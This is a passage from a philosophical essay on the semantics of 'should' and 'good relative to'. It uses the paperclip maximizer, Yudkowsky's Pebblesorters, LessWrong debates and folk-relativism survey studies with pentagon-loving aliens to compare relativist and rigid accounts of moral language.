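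On either account, "good relative to" differs from "good for", and Fritzson also distinguishes the two. Cullity finds three ordinary meanings of "good for Walter": something benefits Walter, serves his purposes, or is good according to him. The table uses the first meaning. Its examples include Walter, on the assumption that the print run in Peru would halve the value of the few stamps he owns, and the father discussed earlier, whose depression leaves him unmoved by his daughter's job. The tree example is Schroeder's.

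| Case | Is it good for them? | Is it fitting for them to favour it? | Do they favour it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The print run, for Walter | No, it costs him money | Only if more stamps are worth wanting | Yes |
| The daughter's job, for her depressed father | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Rain, for a tree | Yes | No, trees can't favour anything | No |

Philosophers disagree about which of these ideas we can do without. Schroeder finds "good for" perfectly clear and "good relative to" obscure. In *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’* (2020), Hurka argues that "good for" adds no useful concept, because it is either merely descriptive or reducible to "simply good". Yet he had earlier used relative goodness to interpret Sidgwick.

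In that earlier paper, Hurka denies that Sidgwick was talking about what benefits a person. Sometimes Sidgwick used "my own good" for the part of the good located in me, such as my own pleasure. At other times, especially when he discussed egoism, he used "good for" to mean good relative to someone. Hurka thinks Sidgwick blurred these two uses because egoism was the only agent-relative view he considered, and an egoist thinks that what is good relative to each person is always some state of that person. Someone could deny the egoist's claim without contradiction. A father who spends his savings on his daughter's training may leave himself worse off, but a self-referential altruist can still say that the outcome is better relative to him.

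## The paperclip maximizer and the word "should"

Franz, Hans and the two parents rank outcomes differently, but all of them care about people, while the paperclip maximizer cares only about paperclips. Suppose it owns a tonne of steel, enough for about a million paperclips or ten hospital beds. A nurse tells it that it shouldn't make the paperclips, and it answers that it should. Both know how many paperclips the steel would make and that the beds would do more for the sick. Since neither is mistaken about these facts, we can't tell whether they disagree about anything until we know what "should" refers to.

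Yudkowsky invented a whole species with a similarly strange goal. The Pebblesorters of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, which he published in 2008, care only about building heaps with a correct number of pebbles. They can't say what makes a number correct, but a reader can work out that the correct numbers are the primes. Their Great Leader Biko once built a heap of 91, and his followers copied it. Over the next few centuries educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was incorrect, and they finally scattered every such heap, including Biko's original, which he had made from 91 different gemstones. The trouble with 91 is that it equals 7 × 13. Two Pebblesorter peoples also fought a war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. (103 × 19 = 1,957.)

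A human mathematician could have settled the dispute behind that war without caring about pebbles, because she would only have been reporting arithmetic. Biko's followers were wrong by their own standard for a long time, so when Pebblesorters say "correct", they can't just mean "what Pebblesorters currently approve of".

### Three accounts of one sentence

We can compare theories of "should" by asking whether "The maximizer should make paperclips" is true when the nurse says it and when the maximizer says it.

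James Dreier defended speaker relativism in *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990). He starts from *internalism*, the thesis that nobody can sincerely accept a moral judgement without having some motive to act on it. If that connection is part of the concept of a moral judgement, a theory of accepting moral judgements has to explain it. Speaker relativism explains it by making moral words refer to the speaker's own standards, so that anyone who calls an act wrong is ascribing to it a property they are already motivated to avoid.

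*Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* (Dreier 2009) states the view using Kaplan's distinction between character and content. A *moral system* is a formal object that specifies which acts are wrong in each possible world. The character of "wrong" is a rule that takes the speaker's moral system and returns an ordinary property as the word's content. When Alastair, a committed utilitarian, says that it is sometimes permissible to imprison an innocent person, he means that doing so is sometimes among the options that produce the most happiness, a fact anyone could state without using moral words.

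On this account, our sentence is false when the nurse says it and true when the maximizer says it. This assumes that counting paperclips can serve as a moral system. Dreier's definition is formal enough to allow that, though many people would say the maximizer has no morality at all.

A different kind of relativist uses the standards of whoever the sentence is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *agent relativism* and contrasts it with *appraiser relativism*, which uses the standards of the person judging. (Neither is the same as a goal being agent-relative.) If "should" refers to the agent's standards, our sentence is true no matter who says it. People often talk this way about means to an end. We might say that a chess program should move its rook, even if we hope it loses.

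Gilbert Harman's relativism combines the two. He treats "ought" as a relation between an agent, an act, some considerations, and the attitudes that would motivate the agent. Saying that someone ought to do something, in what Harman calls an *inner judgement*, implies that they have motivating reasons to do it. He thinks people mostly get such reasons from implicit agreements with one another, and the speaker and the agent must both be parties to the agreement. Harman's example was beings from outer space who don't care about human life. He thought it would be odd to say that they ought not to harm us, though we could still fight them. So he would probably advise the nurse not to use "ought" about the maximizer.

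In Yudkowsky's account, "should" rigidly names one standard, whoever is speaking and whoever they are speaking about. It is roughly the standard that human beings are trying to apply when they argue about right and wrong, and it includes life, happiness, fairness and many other things. Our sentence is therefore false when the nurse says it, and also when the maximizer says it, provided the maximizer uses the English word "should" as we do. The maximizer may have its own word for whatever guides its choices, and we could translate that word as "leads to the most paperclips". When it uses that word about making paperclips, it says something true, and the nurse can agree. Yudkowsky adds that the maximizer could agree with the nurse about what it *should* do, but wouldn't care.

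| Account of "should" | Nurse says it | Maximizer says it | If the nurse denies what the maximizer says, do they contradict each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to the speaker's standard | False | True | No |
| Refers to the standard of the agent spoken of | True | True | Yes, and the nurse is wrong |
| Rigidly names one human standard | False | False | Yes, if the maximizer uses our word; no, if it uses its own |

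Agent relativism seems to accommodate the maximizer here, but it handles "The nurse should make paperclips" less well. The maximizer wants everybody to make paperclips, including the nurse. If "should" depends on the goals of the agent who would act, in this case the nurse, that sentence is false even when the maximizer says it, and the maximizer would need another word to express what it wants from her.

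### What to call the maximizer's standard

Yudkowsky would rather not use "should" for the maximizer's standard, even with a label attached. He once asked why anyone would say that a paperclip maximizer *should* maximise paperclips when "will" serves just as well. A commenter on LessWrong, the web forum where Yudkowsky published many of his essays, replied that "will" does not serve as well. A maximizer less clever than we are might set out to colonise Mars before invading Earth, and we might be able to see that the reverse order would produce more paperclips, so we need some way to say that its plan is a mistake.

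Yudkowsky answered by imagining a slightly irrational maximizer called Clippy and distinguishing four actions. Clippy actually does A. It would do B if it were rational but had limited computing power, C if its computing power were unlimited, and D, the action that really produces the most paperclips, if it also knew everything relevant. He would call B the rational action for Clippy, and he uses "would-want" for what an agent would prefer under some stated improvement. So "should, for Clippy" is ambiguous until we say which improvement we mean. But he conceded that the same is true of people. If a doctor prescribes the best drug on the evidence and it kills a patient with an unknown allergy, she did what she should have done in one sense but not in another. The ambiguity is a reason to use the word carefully, but it doesn't show that only humans can use it.

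His comparison with "true" is a better argument. Suppose a community calls a statement true whenever its scripture records it. We'd say that the statement is recorded in their scripture, not that it is "true for them", as if there were a separate kind of truth. Similarly, he thinks that calling an act "right for the maximizer" wrongly suggests that we and the maximizer have different opinions about the same subject, when the maximizer is interested in a different subject.

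### The 2011 exchange

In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote about metaethics on LessWrong, told its readers that he had studied Yudkowsky's essays but couldn't work out what the theory was. To find out where he was going wrong, he listed five claims he thought Yudkowsky accepted. One was that onlookers can agree on a woman's score on Fred's function without mentioning Fred. Yudkowsky accepted that claim and three others. He did not accept the remaining claim, that nothing is "fundamentally moral" because nothing would have value in a universe with nobody to value anything.

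Yudkowsky asked Muehlhauser to explain what it would be like if something were fundamentally moral. If Muehlhauser couldn't, Yudkowsky said, the phrase was confused and the claim wasn't simply true or false. Yudkowsky admitted that he is mostly indifferent to what happens in universes without observers, but he considered this a fact about his own values, not a truth of metaethics. A paperclip maximizer would care very much how many paperclips such a universe contained. He also denied that objects become valuable whenever somebody values them. In his view, it makes no moral difference whether the maximizer likes paperclips, though others on the forum thought it might matter a little if the maximizer were conscious.

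Muehlhauser had taken the phrase from one of Yudkowsky's essays and said he hadn't known what it meant, so he borrowed a definition from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, on which a thing is intrinsically good if it has its goodness in itself rather than from another source. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether a heap of five pebbles is intrinsically prime or whether somebody has to attach a tag reading "prime". Only changing the number of pebbles could make the heap composite, not swapping the tag. Yudkowsky claims that the awfulness of a murder is just as intrinsic. Either fact is there for anyone to work out, even though we don't care whether heaps are prime and Pebblesorters don't care whether murders are awful.

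The comparison does show that a fact can hold even though few minds care about it, but it helps less with the meaning of "should". Everyone who uses the word "prime" can define it, and almost everyone accepts the same axioms for the natural numbers. Another participant, Wei Dai, pointed out that morality is different. People disagree about how to weigh one person's pain against many people's annoyance, or present pain against future pain, and nobody has found axioms that would settle these disagreements. The Pebblesorters before the war are a closer parallel, because they too used a word they couldn't define. But Yudkowsky stipulated that a single rule lay behind their judgements, and we don't know whether one lies behind ours.

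### "Should" with a subscript

Matt Simpson explained the theory to Muehlhauser by adding subscripts to "should". Should_Simpson means what would best satisfy Simpson's preferences, should_Muehlhauser what would best satisfy Muehlhauser's, and should_Clippy what would produce the most paperclips. Each standard applies to everybody, so by should_Clippy the nurse ought to be making paperclips too. Simpson said that there was no "should" apart from these, and that Yudkowsky uses "should" without a subscript to mean should_human.

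Simpson later admitted that the notation confuses people, because it suggests that "should" is a two-place word with an empty slot for any agent. That is close to what Yudkowsky denies. Simpson therefore proposed writing would_want_Clippy for the maximizer's standard and keeping "should" for the human one.

The subscript "human" is also misleading because it suggests that "should" means "whatever humans want". The participants imagined aliens altering every human brain so that people want only paperclips. If "should" did mean "whatever humans want", people should now make paperclips. Simpson answered that should_human is a particular function, and changing the people who use a function doesn't change the function, just as giving humans a third eye wouldn't change the number 2. On this view, the altered people still *should* look after the sick, but they no longer care. Yudkowsky made the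 same choice when he compared people to the calculator that works out 2 + 3.

The alteration would still matter to anyone trying to find out what the function is. Yudkowsky had proposed building an AI that works out what human beings would want if they knew more and thought better, an idea he calls *coherent extrapolated volition*. If such an AI examined people only after the aliens had altered them, it would conclude that they wanted paperclips. One participant said that we can't expect accurate information about morality from minds that have had morality erased from them. On the rigid account, human brains are evidence about the standard, so altering them can destroy that evidence without changing the standard.

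### Who picked the standard?

In the summary that finally made sense to Muehlhauser, the philosopher Richard Chappell says that for Yudkowsky, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are things like happiness and fairness. The speaker's desires determine which standard the word names, but the standard itself doesn't mention them. If Chappell had the desires of a serial killer, murder would still be wrong, because we describe that situation in our actual language. But he would speak a slightly different language, in which "Murder is right" would be true.

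This makes the theory look like speaker relativism with an extra step. Yudkowsky himself compared it to *moral functionalism*, the view that moral words get their meaning from their place in a network of moral beliefs. Chappell objects that the theory only moves the subjectivity from what "right" means to why it means that. He also thinks it wrongly makes us infallible about our most basic values. If "right" names whatever my most basic values favour, I can know without investigation that those values are right.

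Defenders replied that people can still make mistakes, as Biko's followers did, because they know so little about their own values. Chappell accepted this, but he had in mind mistakes about whether our basic values are right. A lost hiker can be certain that "I am here" is true while having no idea where she is. On Chappell's reading, I'd be just as certain that my basic values are right, even if I had no idea what they were. But it seems possible to know exactly what my basic values are and still wonder whether they're worth having.

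He connects this with Moore's *open question argument*. For any natural property, someone can agree that an act has the property and still sensibly ask whether the act is good. A Pebblesorter could likewise agree that a heap of 103 is prime and ask whether it is correct. The answer is yes, because "correct" in the parable tracks primes, so an open question doesn't always show that two properties are different. Chappell could respond that a Pebblesorter who had finished all the arithmetic and introspection would stop asking, but we might still ask whether an act is good.

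Some of Yudkowsky's defenders said that no theory could be as objective as Chappell wants, because information about morality can be found only in minds, and different minds contain different information. Chappell replied that this supports *error theory*, the view that moral properties would have to be objective and that no such properties exist, so nothing is really right or wrong. Chappell didn't think it gave us a reason to redefine "right" as the name of something that does exist. I find this persuasive as a point about the word, but it doesn't affect the functions. An error theorist can still calculate which option leads to the most paperclips and which best fits the nurse's values.

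A related complaint on LessWrong was that Yudkowsky writes his metaethics "in character", as a human being, when a theory about all moral language should stand back from any particular morality. The reply was that everyone writes in character, and that somebody who defines "morality" in a new, neutral way before discussing it is no longer discussing morality. The reply has a point, because metaethics written in English has to use English moral words somewhere. But so does the complaint, because the maximizer could write a matching treatise in its own language, explaining that its key word rigidly names the number of paperclips and that humans can calculate this number but don't care about it. Every sentence would be as well supported as Yudkowsky's. The nurse and the maximizer can both accept that each of them has a word that names a fixed standard, and that the standards are different.

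### Do they disagree?

Suppose Dreier says that withdrawing from Iraq is not wrong and Alastair says that it is. They disagree, and Dreier treats the disagreement as data. But if "wrong" refers to the speaker's moral system, their statements are compatible.

*Moral Subjectivism* (2003) adds evidence from grammar. If Jack points at a building and says that he lives there, and Jill says "So do I" while pointing at the Ritz, she has said that she lives where *Jack* is pointing. If "wrong" worked like a pointing word, then a bigot who heard a man say that murder is wrong and added "So is homosexuality" would be saying that the first man disapproves of homosexuality, which is obviously not what he means. A relativist might answer that moral words are a special kind of indexical. But belief reports raise a similar difficulty, and Weatherson uses them in *Attitudes and Relativism* to argue that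 moral terms don't vary in this way at all. Walter can't report Ruth's statement "I am hungry" by saying "Ruth thinks that I am hungry", but Dreier can report Alastair's statement "Withdrawing is wrong" by saying "Alastair thinks that withdrawing is wrong".

Dreier partly defends speaker relativism by comparing "wrong" to "here". Two people on the phone in different rooms can disagree about whether a lost umbrella is "here" if it is clear from the conversation that both mean the house. Similarly, "wrong" might refer to the part of their moral systems that the speakers share. The nurse and a colleague could then disagree about who should get the last bed, but the nurse and the maximizer share nothing that "should" could refer to. With this addition, speaker relativism comes quite close to Yudkowsky's account, though Dreier thinks some of the problem would remain.

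The rigid account faces its own version, from a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. They aimed it at *naturalists*, who hold that moral properties are natural ones. Chappell sets out the argument in *moral twin earth* (2011), and it goes roughly like this:

1. A naturalist needs to explain how "right" comes to refer to one natural property and not another. Perhaps it refers to whatever property causally regulates our practices of praise and blame. If that property is maximising happiness, then "right" refers to maximising happiness.
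2. Imagine a Moral Twin Earth, where a society very like ours also praises and blames people, but a different property regulates the practice, such as conformity to certain duties.
3. By the naturalist's explanation, their word "right" refers to that other property. When we say that a lie was right and they say it wasn't, both of us can be correct.
4. But we and they seem to disagree about whether the lie was right, so the explanation in the first step must be wrong.

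On the original Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers is XYZ, a visitor would soon conclude that the locals mean something different by "water", and there would be nothing to argue about. Horgan and Timmons think visitors to Moral Twin Earth, however, would go on arguing.

Some critics accept that the two societies aren't disagreeing, and say they seem to disagree only because we forget the hidden difference between them. Others say that moral words have a shared part of their meaning in addition to their reference, perhaps the role the words play in deciding what to do, and that this is enough for a disagreement. Horgan and Timmons have defended the intuition that the societies disagree against attempts to debunk it, and researchers have since asked ordinary people similar questions about aliens.

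The intuition is strongest when the other society resembles ours. People on Moral Twin Earth praise, blame and give each other reasons, whereas the maximizer may do none of these things. Yudkowsky compares arguing with it to arguing with natural selection, which never held an opinion about whether we should grow old and die. The comparison seems right for a maximizer that only computes and builds. His view has more trouble explaining disagreements between people. In Chappell's example, Bob opposes abortion and Jane supports it, and no further information would change either's mind. If their basic values differ, his view implies they are talking about different things.

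A commenter who rejected Yudkowsky's consequentialism asked whether he was declaring it impossible to disagree with him. Yudkowsky answered that he presumes other humans are asking the same question he is, because they share so many of his motives and might share more if they knew and reflected more. Another commenter suggested that there is a human morality in about the same sense as there is a human height. Yudkowsky liked the remark but thought it might be too optimistic. He said a far more pessimistic version would compare morality with human language, and he took the psychologist Joshua Greene to believe something like that. Heights vary around an average, but there is no average language that speakers of Finnish and Yoruba are both trying to speak. Yudkowsky's theory depends heavily on which comparison is better, which is partly a question for psychologists. If morality is more like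 language, Bob's "should" and Jane's may refer to different standards, in which case the rigid account gives the same result for them as speaker relativism does.

People might be able to disagree without making contradictory statements. In an example from the philosopher C. L. Stevenson, one friend says "Let's go to the cinema" and the other says "No, let's go to the symphony". Neither has said anything false, but they clash. *Expressivists* think that moral disagreement is like this. In Allan Gibbard's version, someone who says that Anthony ought to give battle is expressing a plan to give battle if she is ever in Anthony's exact circumstances, including his moods. The nurse plans to make beds if she is ever in the maximizer's circumstances, and the maximizer plans to make paperclips in those circumstances. They can't carry out both plans with the same lump of steel.

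This describes the conflict well, but Dreier argues that expressivism doesn't solve the problem of disagreement as easily as its supporters hope, because they still have to explain what makes two states of mind disagree. Difference alone isn't enough. If I am in the mood for music and you are in the mood for a film, we can go our separate ways.

### Moral frameworks and moving trains

Harman and Dreier both compare morality with physics. A cup on a table in a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. It has no speed apart from some frame of reference. Before Einstein, people thought that mass and the time between two events were the same for everyone, but these turned out to depend on the frame too. Earlier claims about mass still made sense, because we can reinterpret them as true relative to the frame people were using. Harman proposes treating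 right and wrong the same way. On his view, an act can be right relative to one moral framework and wrong relative to another, and no framework is privileged.

The analogy works for description. "Making paperclips is best relative to the paperclip count" is as objective as "The cup is moving at 100 km/h relative to the track". The nurse and the maximizer can both accept the first claim, just as a passenger and a signalman can agree about the cup.

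The comparison with reference frames works less well when we try to convert one agent's rankings into another's. Physicists have rules for converting measurements between frames. If a passenger walks towards the front of a train moving at 100 km/h, and walks at 5 km/h relative to the train, we can add the speeds to get about 105 km/h relative to the track. But knowing that the nurse ranks ten beds above a million paperclips doesn't let us calculate how the maximizer ranks them. We have to find that out separately.

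The frames also have nothing to do with what the passenger and the signalman want. Either can switch frames to make a calculation simpler, and once they have specified their frames, they have nothing left to argue about. The nurse and the maximizer can specify their frameworks and still fight over the steel. Harman could correctly reply that this is a conflict of aims, not beliefs. But people use "should" to press their side of such conflicts, and nobody uses "at rest" that way. He allowed for this use by suggesting that relativists could also use moral words in a *quasi-absolute* way, to express their attitudes instead of reporting how an act stands in some framework.

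### Treating idealized values as an authority

Several of these theories appeal to what people would value after reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines one such view, which he calls *idealizing subjectivism*: something is valuable relative to an agent if, and because, the agent would value it after some process of idealization, such as learning all the relevant facts. He thinks the dispute about "should" matters little. We can choose a semantics that makes "The maximizer shouldn't make paperclips" true when a hedonist says it, or one that makes the maximizer's "I should" false as a hedonist evaluates it. In his view, agents can still pursue very different things without making any mistake by their own standards, whichever semantics we choose.

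Carlsmith is more worried about how anyone would find the idealized values. This isn't difficult for a simple maximizer, because we can imagine that the goal "maximize paperclips" is written in one part of its program, and that we can make the machine smarter without changing that part. People have no separate goal like this to hold fixed, only a tangle of desires, habits and half-formed principles. Idealization is supposed to produce the coherent values, so we can't check the result against values we had already identified.

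Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This enlarged Carlsmith wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, which compute something that the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand and that probably isn't conscious. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass, but the enlarged Carlsmith says that would be a terrible mistake. Either the enlarged Carlsmith has seen something precious, or he has become a kind of paperclip maximizer. Carlsmith doubts that there is always a fact about which is true.

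Smaller changes raise the same problem. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. The nurse's "should" refers to one standard if her idealization includes reading it, and to another if it doesn't. She can't decide whether to include it by asking her idealized self, because there are two candidates and each would recommend the process that produced her. If the nurse's reflection has no definite outcome, as we saw Fred's might not, the rigid account has no single standard for "should" to name. Wei Dai drew this conclusion about Yudkowsky's theory, and objected that "right" ought to mean something even if human values never settle into a coherent whole.

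Carlsmith concludes that people can choose how much authority to give the verdicts of their idealized selves. The nurse might choose to defer to the version of herself who knows more medicine and ignore the one who has read the novel.

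## The pentagon-loving aliens put to survey participants

Philosophers who argue about what moral words refer to often appeal to what ordinary people would say. Many assume that ordinary people are objectivists, who think that if two people give opposite verdicts on an act, at least one must be mistaken. Early surveys seemed to confirm this. When Goodwin and Darley told participants who accepted a moral claim that another participant had rejected it, about 70% said the other person was surely mistaken.

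Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011) suspected in *Folk Moral Relativism* that people gave such answers because they were picturing someone much like themselves. In the same way, most of us would say that a day simply has 24 hours until somebody reminds us of other planets.

### A student, a Mamilon and a Pentar

The researchers surveyed 223 students at Baruch College in New York. Each student read about two acts. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. In both cases a classmate thinks the act is morally wrong and somebody else thinks it is permissible. The students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two opinions must be wrong.

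Only the dissenter's identity varied between groups. One group read about Sam, an ordinary student at their own college who enjoys football. Another read about a Mamilon, a member of an isolated Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture. The last group read about a Pentar, an alien with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The Pentar closely resembles the paperclip maximizer, but with pentagons instead of paperclips.

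Average agreement was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. Since the midpoint is 4, students tended to think that either Sam or the classmate had to be wrong, but that the Pentar and the classmate could both be right. But opinions varied widely within each group. The standard deviations were all a little above 2, about what we'd get if answers were spread evenly across all seven points. So the average of 4.4 doesn't mean the typical student was undecided about the Mamilon.

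American students may be reluctant to criticise other cultures, so the researchers repeated the study with 151 students in Singapore. They found the same pattern, but weaker. Eta squared, the share of the variation in answers associated with the choice of dissenter, was 0.04 in Singapore and 0.16 in New York.

The other four studies tested further explanations:

- 61 students in Charleston considered all three dissenters, which gave them a chance to notice and correct any inconsistency. Their averages still fell, from 5.2 to 4.3 to 3.7.
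- Another 118 Charleston students read about either American or Algerian offenders. The offender's nationality made no overall difference, but the dissenter's identity did.
- 88 students at Duke University considered disagreements between a classmate and a Mamilon. Agreement that one must be wrong averaged 3.3 for moral questions, such as whether a man may rob the Red Cross to pay for a holiday. It averaged 5.5 for factual ones, such as whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter.
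- 90 more Duke students answered a question about truth or one about reasons. They were less inclined to say that one party must be *incorrect* in the moral cases (2.9) than in the factual ones (4.7). But they were more inclined to say that one party must lack *good reason* in the moral cases (4.4, against 3.0).

The study of offenders bears on agent relativism, the view that everyone who judges Dylan is applying Dylan's standards. If that view is right, two people with opposite verdicts can't both be right, whoever they are. The Charleston students evidently didn't use "wrong" that way. The last study makes it less likely that participants who said both parties could be right meant only that both had sensible grounds for their opinions.

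### Disagreeing without a mistake

Two claims have *exclusionary content* if at least one of them has to be false. Khoo and Knobe (2018), in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, introduce the term with two conversations. If Gabe says that 3,677 is prime and Amanda says it isn't, one of them is wrong. If Kara in Australia says "It's raining here" and Tim in Boston says "It's not raining here", both may be right, and it would be odd for Tim to begin with "No". People who make opposite moral claims clearly disagree, and many philosophers have inferred from this that the claims are exclusionary. The objection that speaker relativism makes moral disagreement impossible relies on this inference.

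Khoo and Knobe asked about disagreement and exclusion separately. In their story, the dissenter says that Dylan did nothing wrong, and a man called Jim interrupts, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." Some of the 248 participants rated whether at least one judgement must be incorrect, and their average ratings fell from 5.1 for the student to 4.4 for the tribesman and 3.8 for the alien. Others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to say "No", and their average ratings stayed high, at 5.6, 5.0 and 5.4.

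A second experiment, with 521 people, asked some of them directly whether the speakers disagreed. When the dissenter was an alien, the average rating was 5.8 for the speakers disagreeing but only 4.2 for one of them being incorrect. In a third experiment, a Pentar said that Napoleon used a helicopter. The ratings in that case did not differ significantly, with 5.6 for saying "No" and 5.2 for one party being incorrect.

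To explain how people can disagree when neither has said anything false, Khoo and Knobe draw on a common view in linguistics. On this view, someone who makes a claim proposes adding it to the *common ground*, the things that everyone in the conversation accepts. Such proposals can conflict, like those in Stevenson's example of the cinema and the symphony. If this is right, a speaker relativist can accept that the nurse and the paperclip maximizer disagree about the steel.

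### Does "wrong" work like "I"?

Beebe argues that most surveys of this kind measure whether participants think conflicting moral views can both be right, not whether they believe in objective moral truth. A participant might think that each culture's norms determine what is wrong there. If two children from the same culture disagree about whether hitting is okay, she will say that only one of them is right, and researchers will count her as an objectivist.

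He thinks the surveys are still informative, and that the best explanation of the results is that ordinary moral words are indexicals, so "wrong" refers to something different when a student says it than when a Pentar does. He prefers this to treating moral claims like "January is a winter month", whose truth depends on where someone assesses it. The Pentar results somewhat support his preference. On the alternative view, at most one of two opposite claims is true from any single position, so a participant who assessed both verdicts from her own position should say that somebody is wrong, even when the dissenter is a Pentar. To say that both are right, she would have to change position halfway through the question.

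But if the surveys are a guide, "wrong" can't just refer to the speaker's own standards. Sam thinks it is permissible to kill a child for being unattractive, so his standards differ from his classmate's, yet participants mostly thought that one of them must be wrong. The results fit better if "wrong" refers to the standards of the speaker's community. Khoo and Knobe likewise note that Dreier's speaker relativism would need some modification to predict these results.

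The variation in answers is a bigger problem for Beebe. Competent speakers know the rule for an indexical, and nobody doubts that "I am hungry" and "I am not hungry" can both be true when different people say them. If "wrong" followed a similar rule, we'd expect much more agreement about the Pentar.

### Did the Pentar understand the stabbing?

In *Folk Moral Objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) doubt that participants thought the dissenter and the classmate were judging the same act. The story about Dylan doesn't rule out that the passer-by consented or had done something to deserve the stabbing. A participant might suppose that the Mamilon thought the stabbing was a ritual, and agree that a ritual stabbing could be permissible.

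They first repeated the original design with 615 American adults recruited online. The table compares their averages with earlier ones for the claim that at least one party must be wrong, mistaken or incorrect.

| Study | Participants | Fellow student or American | Amazonian tribesman | Alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues, Study 1 | 223 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, Study 3 | 61 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
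| Khoo and Knobe, Experiment 1 | 248, about half on this question | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Khoo and Knobe, Experiment 2 | 521, about half on this question | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Sousa and colleagues, Study 1 | 615 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The averages fall from left to right in every row, but the alien's average is above the midpoint in the two largest studies. We can therefore be more confident in the trend than in the claim that most people think a human and a Pentar can both be right.

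Sousa and colleagues also asked participants what they had assumed. On average, participants rated their agreement that the dissenter understood the victim didn't want to be harmed at 5.7 for the American, 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar. They even slightly agreed (4.6) that they had assumed the Pentar thought the purpose of the killing was to make pentagons.

These assumptions account for only part of the effect. The Pentar's average on the main question was 1.5 points below the American's. After the researchers controlled for what participants assumed the dissenter knew about the victim's wishes and about American moral opinion, the gap was still 1.1 points. They note that participants may have made other assumptions that the study did not measure.

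Study 2 used a rewritten story with 244 new participants. The murdered child is now "healthy", and the student stabs an "innocent" person "against their will". The dissenter thinks the act is not wrong "even if Americans think it is wrong". Participants chose one of three answers instead of using a scale. Study 3 used only the stabbing, with 238 participants, and varied what the alien could feel and whether it understood that people dislike being stabbed because it hurts.

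| Dissenter | Only the person who condemns the act is correct | Both are correct | There is no truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: American | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Study 2: Mamilon | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| Study 2: alien without human feelings | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Study 3: alien that feels and understands | 74% | 6% | 19% |
| Study 3: alien that understands but doesn't feel | 70% | 23% | 7% |
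| Study 3: alien that does neither | 48% | 34% | 18% |

When the alien had no feelings, understanding raised the share of participants who gave the first answer from 48% to 70%. Sousa and colleagues found no significant difference between the two aliens that understand, but they had combined the last two columns. About 18 people chose "Both are correct", the relativist answer, for the alien without feelings, compared with about 5 for the one with feelings. So some participants still seem to have been relativists about an alien that understood what it was judging.

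The redesigned studies also leave out the pentagons. The aliens are still called Pentars, but the descriptions cover only what they feel and understand. So we can't tell from these studies what people would say about an alien that understands everything relevant but wants something else.

In Studies 4a and 4b, which had no aliens, a Mamilon called Baako carries out the act himself, in a society that accepts it, and an outsider condemns it. In Study 4b, with 254 participants, the outsider says that the act is inherently wrong, whatever the local norms. When Baako kills a healthy child he finds unattractive, 92% thought the outsider was correct, but only 37% did when the child was dying of a contagious disease. When he stabs a young man, 81% thought so if he does it to show his power, 43% if it is a rite of passage and 47% if it is a punishment. In Study 4a, with 204 participants and a less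 explicit statement from the outsider, the figures were 88% for both unjust acts (killing the healthy child and stabbing to show power), 58% for killing the sick child and 66% for the rite of passage.

Sousa and colleagues conclude that people consider a harmful act objectively wrong if they think it unjust. The high figures for the unjust acts support this better than the contrast does, since people who rejected the outsider's claim about the dying child may have thought the killing wasn't wrong at all. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only Americans and a few acts, and that they changed too many things at once to know which one made the difference.

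### Tolerance and replications

Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, find the criticism of the Pentar study convincing but suggest another explanation of its results. Someone who says that both parties can be right may be showing tolerance, and people may be more willing to tolerate a shocking opinion in an alien than in a classmate. In their first study, 210 participants judged a man by one survey answer. They considered him more tolerant, more empathic and better company if he had said that each side can be correct by its own standards.

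It is less clear that a wish to make a good impression affects people's own answers. Telling participants that someone who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate them had no effect. The explanation also fits poorly with the Duke students' answers about reasons, since people who want to seem tolerant would hardly be more willing in moral cases than in factual ones to say that one side has no good reason.

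Others have also replicated the original effect. FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication from 2018. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, report another with children, though they complain that pentagon-obsessed aliens are unrealistic or too funny. Wright had also worked on the 2011 study. She and Pölzler think most people are objectivists about some moral questions and not others. In studies by Wright and her colleagues, the share of objectivist answers ranged from 5% to 85%, depending on the moral statement.

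### From verdicts on Dylan to the pentagon goal

None of the researchers asked participants about the pentagon goal itself. Someone can think the Pentar's verdict on Dylan may be correct without having a view on whether more pentagons would be good or whether the Pentar ought to make them. The closest evidence is the dispute about Napoleon's helicopter, where participants tended to think the human and the Pentar couldn't both be right. They would presumably say the same about a dispute over how many pentagons a wall contains. An outsider would use that sort of fact to work out how well the wall serves the Pentar's goal.

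People's use of "wrong" is evidence of what the word means in English, but people can understand a word and still say false things with it. Khoo and Knobe imagine a survey about the word "here". One person says the speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second, and someone elsewhere says it isn't 186,000 miles per second here. Participants who believe light travels at different speeds in different places will answer that both could be right. They are mistaken about physics, but they understand "here". Similarly, even if most people think the Pentar's verdict might be correct, they could be mistaken about morality.

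Sarkissian and colleagues suggest that philosophers may not need to explain why ordinary people are objectivists, because many people may not be. Even if English speakers use "wrong" relative to a community, a philosopher could recommend reserving the word for one fixed standard, but would have to defend that recommendation with something other than a survey.

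## The meat-eater who advises a vegetarian

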